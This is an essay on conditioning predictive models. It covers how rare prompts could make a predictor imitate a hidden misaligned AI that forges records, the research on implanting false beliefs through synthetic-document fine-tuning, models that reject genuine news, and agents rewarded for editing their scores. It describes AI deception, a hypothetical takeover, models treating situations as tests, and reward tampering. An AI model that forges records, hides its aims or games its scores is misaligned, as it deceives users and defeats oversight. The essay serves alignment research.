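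One remedy is to make the condition look like a real observation, for example by training a second model to reject any input it recognises as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this will work, because some features of the real world are easy to check but very hard to fake. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but a user who needs to show the predictor a world where somebody has found the factors cannot supply them.

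The other remedy is to let the model recognise the prompt but have it predict what its records would show if the condition held. Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether training favours the kind of generalisation that would produce such a model. They expect AI companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that responds to a question by extending it is useless for almost everything. Even then, a strange first page might be more likely to appear in a database of prompts than anywhere else on the internet.

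As machines improve, superb work becomes more likely to have come from a machine. The earlier chess example compared a superb game in 1990 with one in 2022, and the difference can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose machines played 10,000 of a million recorded games, and one human game in 10,000 reaches some very high standard. Humans then account for 99 of the superb games. If half of the machine games reach the standard, machines account for 5,000, so a superb game has a 98 percent chance of coming from a machine, even though machines played only 1 percent of all the games. If the machines were from 1990, when perhaps one machine game in a million was that good, the same game would almost certainly be human.

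A user who asks for better research than people usually produce is in the same position. The higher the standard, the more likely an AI wrote the paper. The paper could still be correct, since an AI can make a genuine discovery, but the user now depends on what kind of AI the predictor is imitating. The most worrying kind forges results on purpose.

A related problem arises when a user feeds a model's output back to it as a new condition. If the model recognises the text as its own, almost any continuation is a correct prediction, because whatever it writes next is by definition what it would have written. Hubinger and colleagues think this would make it very hard to guarantee how the model will behave.

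### The GPT-3.5 samples

For their January 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues gave only the alignment title to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to zero, so the model chose the most likely next piece of text at every step. It began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem." It then gave general advice about defining a system's goals.

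They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault report. This time the generated text announced "a full solution" and outlined a report covering the current state of the problem, a comprehensive approach and the implications for further research. The sample ended without a solution.

Both outputs are what one would expect from the argument. A bare title suggests an essay about the problem, while the name of a research group suggests a report that at least claims to solve it. Hubinger and colleagues say that the second prompt seemingly got the model's best attempt, but that they could not know whether it had. The sample reads more like the introduction to a paper that overstates its results.

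They also list reasons for caution. They used their first sample for each prompt, which avoided picking the best of many but left only one output per prompt to compare. An earlier draft included an example with a future date instead of the ARC label, which they removed after more tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real. OpenAI had also trained the model with human feedback, so it was not a pure predictor. They tried some of the prompts on davinci, which had only been pre-trained, but at temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised text. It still seemed to assign a low probability to a real solution under that title.

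The tests with dates used another version, text-davinci-002. The researchers asked it to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, although the text contained no other clues to the date. One possible explanation is that the model treated text from the future as fiction, but Hubinger and colleagues only "weakly believe" this. The same article could be rejected with a date in 2050 and accepted again with one in 2100. The model also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms take place, and a report of snow in New York in July.

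Their best guess was that models of the time mostly predicted text from an alternative present rather than from the future. If so, the user's request is harder to satisfy, because a solution that could plausibly exist in 2050 would be astonishing today.

In another sample, text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article called "The future of AI" and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that, by the end, the model was predicting that the author was most likely an AI. When they asked for the author at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia. They acknowledge that training as an assistant might have made the model more likely to mention AI. They could reproduce the sample on the same day but not later, even at temperature zero. These samples are anecdotal evidence that models infer who wrote a text, and they come from systems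 that are now about four years old.

### Do models work out where a text came from?

The web contains plenty of false success for a predictor to learn from, including miracle cures, sales pages, hoaxes and novels. But a model might continue a document's style without inferring its source. It would then write a technical-looking paper no matter how rare real solutions were, and the odds formula would not describe its behaviour.

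Assistant training weakens the argument further. A chatbot that gets the alignment title in a user's message typically makes its own attempt or explains that the problem is open, rather than predicting how a found document continues. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many fine-tuned models might still be predictors, in which case they predict the assistant's reply. They were less sure of this for models trained with human feedback.

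Experiments with *synthetic document fine-tuning* partly test whether models infer where their training documents came from. Researchers choose a false claim, have one model write thousands of documents as if it were true, and train another model on them. An ideal predictor trained on 40,000 new documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F would consider two possibilities, that bakers really use that temperature or that somebody made up the documents.

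Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta. They counted a claim as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged and represented it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge. The claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to what the researchers call egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

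After training, the models treated most of the plausible claims as true. They used them when writing code or making rough estimates, and defended them through four turns of argument against another model. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false helped only slightly. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Models changed their position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

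The egregious claims were more fragile. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified it as false. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before fine-tuning predicted how well the claim would take hold, explaining around 60 percent of the variation on most measures. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule should behave this way, since it should require stronger evidence for a claim to which it assigned a very low probability.

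But signs that the documents were fake had very little influence on the models. Replacing the invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly likely to be machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a warning that somebody had planted it to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. If asked, the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy from the warning.

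In one version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats instead of documents, and it did not come to believe the false facts. A system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told the model that the facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed this prompt, the model answered correctly again. They suggest that the training had changed only how the model plays a role.

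Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, also disregard such warnings. Fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false made the models treat it as true, and labelling the claim as fiction did not prevent this. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that treat the claim as true. A model can learn that the claim is false, but further training tends to undo this. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports the effect for documents marked as fictional and proposes a separate module that edits the training updates so that the model also learns how a document frames a claim.

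A commenter on the forum page for *Negation Neglect* suggested a more charitable explanation. During pre-training, a model reads a lot of text in which people call things "fake news", and it might do better by not automatically believing such labels. If so, the model has learned something about the recording process, which is that a denial is weak evidence. The experiments don't rule this out, but it doesn't clearly explain why a model would ignore a detailed note listing which parts of a document are false.

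Repeating a claim is also easier than acting on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false text. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a card game where the same facts should have determined their choices, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true text. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examined the internal representations of Qwen 3.6-27B after training it to assert false facts and never admit that they were false. The model still represented the truth more strongly for some facts than for others, and the more of the truth it retained, the more misaligned its behaviour became.

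Models accept a false fact less fully when it appears in a prompt than when they learn it in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked field of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. When the researchers decoded its internal activations into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than with no fact in the prompt. The model treated the fact it was supposed to assume as something somebody had told it, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues had feared.

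Sutradhar and Roger removed much of this through training. They fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the marked field. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, their measure of belief rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and to 0.86 with 10,000. When the questions challenged the fact, results were still weakest for egregious facts and for events after the model's training data ended. For the later events, the model had no other information and tended to credit the prompt.

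These results only partly support the argument about faked records. Implausible claims are harder to implant, as the argument predicts, but training on fake documents still implants plausible claims even when the documents carry a clear warning. Fine-tuning might therefore come closer to conditioning on a fact than the theory allows. A model trained on thousands of documents saying that a researcher solved alignment in 2027 might answer as if this were true, but the training would not supply the solution. In both sets of experiments, models invented supporting details for their implanted facts, and this model could invent a solution in the same way.

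### When true news looks fake

A model can also make the opposite error and take a genuine record for a fake. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected the date and accused him of trickery. Its pre-training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

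ChatGPT made a more serious mistake on 3 January 2026, the day US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired magazine asked the free versions of several chatbots the same question about the attack, according to a summary in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes it saying that the user might think otherwise because of sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

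According to a copy of the Wired story *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Anthropic's Claude also wrote at first that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of January 2025, when its knowledge ended. But it then searched the web, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

ChatGPT's explanation has the same form as the argument about faked records. The capture of a president is very unlikely in any given week, and false reports of dramatic events are common, so a report of a capture is probably false. The second premise was reasonable. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found that many viral images of the arrest were AI-generated, although the arrest was real. A chatbot could also deny the capture because its training rewards correcting users who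 seem misinformed, so the episode does not prove that ChatGPT weighed a real capture against a false report.

More systematic evidence comes from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). Zhang and Stadie gave recent AI models news passages from after the models' training data ended and asked whether each was fabricated. The models said yes for nearly half of the genuine passages. Asking about fabrication may itself make a model more suspicious, but an error rate that high would make its judgement of new records nearly useless.

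Models also explain unlikely situations by assuming that someone is testing them. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a factual newsletter about recent events, and the model treated the material in its reasoning as a fictional scenario set in 2025. Gemini models have also treated contrived safety tests as puzzles or as simulations in which their actions had no consequences.

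A famous proof would be a harder case. AI agents might solve a mathematical problem that has been open for decades, and a user might show the news report to a predictor whose data ended in 2024. Judged by that data, the report would look like satire or a company's overclaiming, because people regularly announce false solutions to famous problems and AI systems in 2024 could not solve them.

An outdated estimate of how rare success is can reverse a predictor's conclusion even when its reasoning is correct. To use invented numbers, suppose the predictor's data imply a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI solves such a problem in a given year, and a 1 in 100 chance that a prominent false report appears if none does. The odds that the report is false are then about 100 to 1, which is a fake share of 99 percent. If the chance of a real solution has since risen to 1 in 2, the same formula gives a fake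 share of 1 percent.

A better predictor would allow for years having passed since its data ended and for AI having improved. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text in date order, so that at every step the model has to predict documents later than any it has seen. This would train it to allow for new developments, but mostly over short intervals, so it might still underestimate how much can change in two years. If the old predictor hasn't been trained this way, and a user gives it a true report of a famous proof and asks what mathematicians did next, it may treat the report as a hoax and write an article explaining how it fooled everyone.

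## A hidden manipulator who forges whatever is asked for

Human error and invention produce some false records much more easily than others. A novelist can make up a page of endorsements, but nobody accidentally writes ten years of consistent news articles, laboratory data and forum arguments. A capable AI might forge all of these on purpose. A *manipulator* is a hypothetical AI that exists inside the world being predicted, has goals that conflict with people's, and arranges the records that others will look for.

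The manipulator can cause harm even if it doesn't exist. Suppose a user conditions the predictor on documents reporting that researchers solved the alignment problem, then asks for their paper. If the predictor infers that a hidden AI forged the documents, the correct continuation is what that AI would have written. The user gets the predictor's best prediction of a design that looks sound but would give the AI control, and may build it.

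### Why a rarer condition makes a manipulator likelier

James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger work out the odds in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Let x be the *natural probability* of a condition, meaning the probability that the records meet it in a world with no manipulator. They assume that a manipulator would make the records meet the condition with a probability of about 1. Bayes' rule then gives

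$$\text{odds of a manipulator after the condition} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{x}$$

If the prior odds of a manipulator are 1 to 1,000, then for every 1,000 worlds with a manipulator there are a million without one. If the user's condition has a natural probability of 1 in 1,000, the records meet it in all 1,000 manipulated worlds and in 1,000 of the natural ones, so the odds become even. Hubinger and colleagues describe this threshold as a floor. When a condition's natural probability is below the predictor's prior for a manipulator, the predictor will more often than not produce the manipulator's text.

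The probability x has to count every way of meeting the condition without a manipulator, including ordinary error and fiction. Suppose real success has a probability of one in a million, but human authors produce a false record of it in 1 world in 100. Then x is about 1 in 100, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 on a manipulator rise only to 1 to 10. The user will almost certainly get a fake record, probably one made by humans. A manipulator becomes the main danger when human mistakes and stories would rarely meet the condition.

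The rarest condition a user should accept also depends on how well the alternatives work. Lucassen and Hubinger advise never using a condition whose natural probability is below the prior odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds that the best alternative succeeds. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the best alternative works half the time, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the alternative works only one time in ten, the limit drops to 1 in 9,000, and nine in ten outputs at that limit would come from a manipulator. They recommend staying well above the limit, because going near it would require extraordinary confidence in one's estimates.

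### A plan with an easy step and a hard step

Even a risky condition can be a better bet than acting in the real world. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a plan with two independent steps, an easy one that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a hard one that succeeds with probability 0.1. Let n be the probability that the predictor gives to a world free of manipulators before the user adds any condition. If n is 0.9 and the user conditions on both steps succeeding, the probability that the output comes from such a world is

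$$\frac{n x_1 x_2}{n x_1 x_2 + (1-n)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.081 + 0.1} \approx 0.45$$

The same formulas give the results for the other ways of dividing up the plan.

| What the user does | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Conditions on both steps in one run | 0.45 |
| Carries out the easy step, conditions on the hard one | 0.43 |
| Conditions on each step in a separate run | 0.42 |
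| Conditions on the easy step, carries out the hard one | 0.09 |
| Carries out both steps in reality | 0.09 |

With separate runs, the output for the easy step is free of manipulators with probability 0.89 and the output for the hard step with probability 0.47, so both are free of them with probability 0.42. A single run does slightly better because the user faces the 10 percent prior chance of a manipulator only once. If each step instead had a 0.3 probability of success, both would still succeed 9 percent of the time, but separate runs would do better, at 0.53 against 0.45. Neither success would then be rare enough to make a manipulator the most likely explanation.

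In these figures, any output from a manipulator-free world counts as a success and any output from a manipulator counts as a total loss. The figures also depend on the assumption that the real world has no manipulator, even though the predictor gives one a 10 percent chance. Lucassen and Hubinger's justification is that if the real world did contain one, people would have lost already. When n is 0.5 or less, conditioning on a plan never works better than carrying it out.

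The comparison also treats a failed plan as equally final whether it fails in reality or in a prediction. That is reasonable for someone who has one chance to prevent a catastrophe. Someone looking for a new drug can usually try again, so a 55 percent chance of a forged and dangerous answer would be much worse than a 91 percent chance of having to start over.

### Would such an AI exist, and would it bother?

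These calculations use the predictor's prior. A user may be sure that no hidden superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, controls the news. But a predictor that learns about the world only through records can't entirely rule one out, especially if the AI would hide. Hubinger and colleagues think that uncertainty about what is happening inside AI companies could make this prior quite high by the time predictors are good enough to be useful. A predictor can consider the possibility of a malign superintelligence, as people do, even if its training data contains no examples of one.

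Recent training data should make a predictor assign a higher probability to a hidden manipulator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI systems deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves. But the 1/x update requires an AI that can secretly rewrite the world's records, which is far more than sometimes deceiving its users.

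It is also unclear why an AI that already controls its world would stage research for outsiders. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it might suspect its world is only a prediction and want to influence the people reading it. They also mention decision theories under which an agent could have reason to act for the sake of worlds where it does not exist. The effort would be small relative to the AI's resources. They imagine an AI with whole galaxies at its disposal that spends a thousand years making humans produce fake alignment research.

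Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that not every such AI would care, but argue that the danger is present as long as some would. That is true, but the prior should then count only those that would. If one in a hundred would, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 100,000, and the user can safely ask for something a hundred times rarer.

An AI could also satisfy some conditions for a more ordinary reason. Before taking control, it might publish a flawed alignment solution so that people in its own world build it, without ever thinking about predictors. That would explain why a solution suddenly appeared, but such an AI would have no reason to stage a new religion or two thousand years of careful regulation.

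### Guessing what the user will ask for

In a comment on the 2022 post, Adam Jermyn pointed out that the result depends heavily on how well the manipulator can foresee the condition. If the manipulator has to guess and is right with probability p, the odds of a manipulator are multiplied by p/x instead of 1/x. When p is smaller than x, meeting the condition is evidence against a manipulator.

Jermyn proposed making the manipulator's guess harder by listing ten equally good strategies and choosing one at random. A manipulator that knew the list would then have at most a 0.1 probability of guessing correctly. There might be a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction, and the user could condition on any one of them.

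Lucassen replied with a numerical example. Conditioning on an event with a natural probability of 1/4 raises the odds of a manipulator fourfold if the manipulator can foresee the condition. If the user instead picks the condition at random from four such events, only one of which can happen, the manipulator guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds don't change. But the four events cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway, and the user gains nothing by conditioning.

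If each of the four events instead has a natural probability of 1/8, the manipulator still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so conditioning on the randomly chosen event doubles the odds of a manipulator. Conditioning on "one of these four events happens" also doubles them, because its natural probability is 1/2. Choosing an event at random therefore does no better than using the broader condition. Jermyn agreed that the advice amounts to using the least specific condition that works, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising.

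In the reply, Lucassen assumes that the manipulator knows the list. If it doesn't, p could be much lower, but the protection then comes from the manipulator's ignorance, not from the random choice. Keeping the list secret might be difficult, because an AI in a predicted near future could read the forum posts where researchers discuss their favourite conditions. And if several of the events can happen together, the manipulator can arrange them all.

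Hubinger and colleagues consider using chance differently, to get the predictor to describe a world in which nobody acts on its output, since a prediction that people read can change what happens. People could commit to ignoring the output whenever a quantum random number generator gives a particular number, and the user could then condition on that number. Even a superintelligence could not influence a truly random number, but the predictor has only a record that the number came up, and the manipulator might have hacked the generator or tricked people into using one that was not random.

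### What a weak predictor could forge

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a manipulator's output defeats the user immediately. But a predictor can only guess what an AI more intelligent than itself would say. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the guess could still be dangerous. They compare the predictor to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Trusting that researcher would be foolish, and trusting hundreds of them could threaten humanity's survival.

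This is a good reason not to rely on such a predictor, but it does not make every forged output fatal. Human experts have some chance of finding a flaw devised by a predictor of roughly human ability. The assumption becomes more plausible as the predictor improves.

### A manipulator or an odd human history

One of the most ambitious conditions in *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a world that bans most machine learning research in 2000, spends 2 percent of its income on alignment and keeps this up until 4000, when its researchers publish a textbook with the solution.

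A commenter worried about conditioning on a similarly strange world that outlaws simulations. The most likely explanation for such a world might be that a deceptive AI had already taken over and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people would simulate it. The person who replied asked why this would be more likely than "humans happened to do this weird thing". The commenter had relied on a theoretical prior that favours explanations with short descriptions, but a language model learns its prior from a huge amount of text about how people behave.

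The reply is right that strangeness alone does not point to an AI, because people have founded many strange religions and passed many strange laws. The conclusion depends on how x compares with the prior odds of a manipulator multiplied by p. For a ban lasting two thousand years, x is extremely small, but p may also be small if the manipulator would have to foresee every detail of the condition. Neither commenter estimated these numbers.

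Hubinger and colleagues point out that the whole field might be further along, which also limits how small x can be. Suppose a user conditions on somebody solving alignment this year and estimates the probability at one in a million. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that the field is more advanced, and a solution this year would then have a probability of 1 in 10, x is at least 1 in 2,000. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 of a hidden manipulator then rise to at most 2 to 1, rather than the 1,000 to 1 implied by the user's estimate.

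### Asking for less

The easiest remedy is to leave out details. A user who wants a good alignment paper does not need to specify who wrote it, in which month, or after which meeting. Three independent details, each with a probability of 1 in 5, would divide x by 125 and multiply the odds of a manipulator by up to 125. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend the broadest condition that is sufficient for the result. But overclaimers and novelists can meet a vague condition more easily, so this lowers the risk of a manipulator somewhat while raising the risk of ordinary fakes.

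Users can also avoid asking for more than the predictor can deliver. If a predictor can't solve alignment, a prompt that presents a complete solution makes an AI author more likely without making the answer better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, trying them in order and stopping when the results no longer improve. This requires somebody who can judge the results. The method also can't be used for work beyond what a large group of very capable people could achieve, because a predictor would attribute such work to an AI however the user phrased the condition.

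A third way to keep the condition mild is to predict only a few years ahead. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes asking for the contents of an alignment forum five years from now, perhaps on the condition that researchers spent more time on the most important problems. The user could then ask what those researchers wish they had done differently. If the yearly chance that a manipulator appears is 2 percent, about 10 percent of five-year histories will contain one, compared with 64 percent of fifty-year histories. But a major discovery is less likely in a short period, so asking for a complete solution within a year could cancel the benefit.

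Running many short predictions in parallel can produce more research if the problem can be divided, but the risks add up. If each run has a 1 percent chance of predicting a manipulator and the runs are independent, a hundred runs have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If the predictor is certain whether manipulators exist and only the user is uncertain, all the runs share the same answer and the total stays at 1 percent. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a manipulator could prevent this by hiding well enough to keep the predictor uncertain. A majority vote across the runs would help only if a single manipulated output is harmless.

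Some research has to build on earlier results. A user might try to get fifty years of it by asking for five years of research, conditioning on that research existing today, and repeating this ten times. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* warns that this almost guarantees a powerful AI in the predicted world, because five years of research would not normally appear overnight.

### Choosing worlds with less powerful AI

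A user can instead try to lower the prior probability of a manipulator, rather than make the condition milder. They could train the predictor only on old data and ask about the period between the end of that data and the present, when a manipulator should be much less likely to have existed. But the predictor would have less to learn from, and if the data stopped before the internet, there would probably be too little to train a useful model.

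A user could also train a predictor on data up to 2022 but ask it about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. The training data would show that no such war took place. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predictor might infer that the war report was fiction or that superintelligences had manipulated the past. It might also assume its own existence and predict only histories in which somebody builds it.

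Another option is to condition on events that slow AI down. Hubinger and colleagues list broken supply chains, a solar flare, a disaster that destroys chip factories, and a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Jermyn suggests a milder event, a US ban on exporting AI chip designs, which he thinks would delay chip production by a few years while companies built new factories.

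Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit. Suppose that out of 1,000 worlds, one already contains a manipulator and another 200 will produce one within ten years. A user conditions on a disaster that has a natural probability of 1 in 20 and would stop all 200 from producing one. About 50 worlds meet this condition naturally, and one more meets it because its manipulator stages the disaster. The risk of manipulation drops from 20 percent to about 2 percent. But if the user then also asks for a result with a natural probability of 1 in 100, only half a natural world remains on average, alongside the one manipulated world, so the output is twice as likely to come from the manipulator as from a natural world.

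A condition about the future can prevent new manipulators from arising but cannot remove one that already exists. The user may also misjudge how unlikely the condition is. A predictor with a better model of international politics might assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, which would make the condition more dangerous than the user expected. For future events, the user could reduce this risk by first asking the predictor for its probabilities.

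Jermyn considers going further by conditioning on a new religion that values only human work and turns civilisation away from AI. He stresses that events delaying AI have to come before the religion. If a society's values changed dramatically while somebody could still have built a powerful AI, the predictor might attribute the change to an AI.

Users could also accept that an AI may write the answer and try to make that AI trustworthy, for example by conditioning on every major company using the safest known way to build AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a useful backup. As a main strategy, it requires people to know a good way to build trustworthy AI, in which case they could use it directly.

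Another possible intervention is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, which might teach the predictor that its records never include such text, even in a world full of AIs. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this would work. A few missed documents would teach the predictor that AI text sometimes gets through, and nobody understands how a model generalises from the way people collected its data. Worse, a superintelligence could persuade humans to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

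Lucassen and Hubinger consider removing information that makes a manipulator seem likely, which would directly lower the prior probability of one. That would leave the predictor with less information about AI, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use it for AI safety research.

### Data from a simulation

These remedies all assume that the predictor's records come from the ordinary world. But a predictor might assign some probability to its training data coming from a computer simulation, whose operators can change the simulated world at any moment. A future AI might run many such simulations to influence what the predictor outputs. Lucassen and Hubinger exclude this possibility by assumption, but Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a separate major problem.

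Choosing a different condition helps little, because anything that can happen in the world can also happen in a simulation of it. An unlikely condition makes a simulation more probable for the same reason it makes a manipulator more probable. The predictor's prior for being in a simulation therefore sets a second lower limit. Using older data would not reduce this limit, since somebody could simulate the past as easily as the present.

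As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical concept of its cameras, meaning the particular process that records its data. That process might be people writing on the internet and a company collecting the pages. The predictor may be uncertain about the details, but it predicts only what that process would record. What cameras inside a simulation would show is irrelevant, because they are different cameras. A more open-ended predictor allows for any process that could have produced its data, including a simulation.

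Nobody knows how to ensure that training produces the fixed kind. A predictor might never learn to consider simulations, because doing so does not help it during training. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* offers the related hope that a sudden switch to a simulation hypothesis would be difficult, because a model builds up its picture of the world gradually and has to keep predicting well throughout. But if training produces a very general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations automatically. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that being confident about this will probably require examining the model's internals.

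Even with a fixed idea of its cameras, a predictor might describe people who believe they are in a simulation. If everything in their world goes improbably well, they may start to suspect that it is simulated and behave differently. The user could add that the researchers are very sceptical of such ideas, but this extra condition makes the predicted world a little less likely.

### Replies and tests since 2023

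No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test whether rarer conditions make a predictor more likely to imitate a manipulator. Researchers could run a small test by training a model on invented histories in which a forger appears at a known rate, then checking whether the forger's share of the model's outputs grows as 1/x.

The argument has attracted little debate. Hudson (2024) reports in *The Case for Predictive Models* that the 2023 paper drew mostly positive reactions but little discussion, and that its ideas largely failed to catch on. A commenter replied that a predictor imitating a deceptive AI still looked like a huge problem.

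Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, defends a closely related claim. Even a weak model can try to imitate a superintelligent AI, but it will do it badly, so further training that rewards good results will favour simpler characters, such as the AIs of science fiction. Hubinger thinks the misaligned characters seen so far mostly resemble these fictional ones. As the model improves, the same training may start to favour its best guess at a real superintelligence, which could be misaligned and much better at hiding it. Here the training reward selects the character, rather than a condition set by a user.

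He has also become less worried that pre-training alone will create a misaligned model, and has lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from that cause from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. This estimate concerns goals the predictor itself might have, but a predictor with no goals could still accurately predict a manipulator that has them.

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to changing the problem itself. Their predictor would learn from data that distinguish "somebody claimed that the treatment worked" from "the treatment worked". It would treat most ordinary documents as claims, but could also estimate the probability that a claim is true. A user could then, in principle, ask how likely it is that a hidden AI wrote a paper, instead of inferring this from the paper's text.

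Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labeling step must achieve but do not yet give a finished algorithm for it. They also require the observations in the training data "not to be adversarially curated". A manipulator that forged those observations would break this requirement, so their accuracy argument does not cover the case Lucassen and Hubinger describe.

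## Agents and runs selected by their recorded score

The manipulator is hypothetical, but an agent acting in the real world can also produce a false record of its own success. This matters when developers use a predictor to choose an agent's actions, or train an agent only on its past runs that scored well.

*Return conditioning* is a common way to turn a predictor into an agent. The predictor trains on logs of past runs, for example of a video game. Each log lists what the player saw and did, and the total score, called the return. The predictor learns to predict the next action from the situation and the final score. To use it, someone enters a high score at the start of a new run, as if the run had already ended well, and carries out the actions it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021.

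Selecting agents or runs by their logged score is another observation conditional, because the score is a record. The model predicts what players with that score usually did, which may not be what earns a good score.

### Luck and skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a one-move game. A safe move always earns 1 point. A gamble earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. A second gamble is worse on average. The training data come from a player who picks among the three moves at random.

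In 300 runs, this player makes each move about 100 times. All 100 safe moves end with a score of 1, and so do 50 of the runs with the first gamble. A model told to assume a score of 1 therefore learns from 150 runs, a third of which were gambles, and it gambles a third of the time. Its average score is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although it could have had 1 point every time. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

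The lucky runs' scores are real, but they overstate what the gamble will earn next time, because conditioning removed the 50 runs in which the gamble lost.

Hidden knowledge can mislead a model in a similar way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so profits on every trade. A model is trained on the trades but not on what the expert knew, so it chooses between buying and selling at random and loses money half the time. It still predicts a profit after each trade, because every trade in its data was profitable.

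### Conditioning on an average score

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups and replaces each run's score with its group's average. The groups must not separate lucky runs from unlucky ones, so ESPER trains the sorting against a second model, which is trained to predict how the environment will respond to each move. The sorting gets a worse training score if knowing a run's group improves these predictions, and a better one if knowing the group helps to predict the player's actions.

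In the gambling game, a good sorting has one group per move. Every run with the first gamble is then labeled −2.5, even if it won, and a user who asks for 1 point gets only the safe move.

Paster and colleagues prove that return conditioning reaches a goal reliably only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. The proof applies to a model that uses the whole history of the run. They added this condition after other researchers found a counterexample.

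The tests of ESPER used the gambling game and two others. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column one time in five. Half of the training data came from a player that dropped pieces only in that column, which wins only if the opponent makes this mistake. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the goal was to build a tile worth 128. The highest possible average score in each game was 1.

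| Game | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

With a simpler network, return conditioning scored 0.24 in Connect Four, while ESPER still scored 0.99. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can depend on the training settings.

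ESPER removes luck from the score but would not remove reliable tampering. Suppose the gambling game had a fourth move that edits the scoreboard to show 2 points. The edit works every time, so its group has an average recorded score of 2, and a user who asks for 2 points gets the edit. The edit meets the theorem's condition because its result doesn't depend on luck.

### When imitating success improves an agent

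Despite these problems, imitating successful runs is a standard step in training language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains what it achieves. Let V be an agent's overall chance of success in some situation, and Q(a) its chance of success if it takes action a there. If a new agent imitates only the successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

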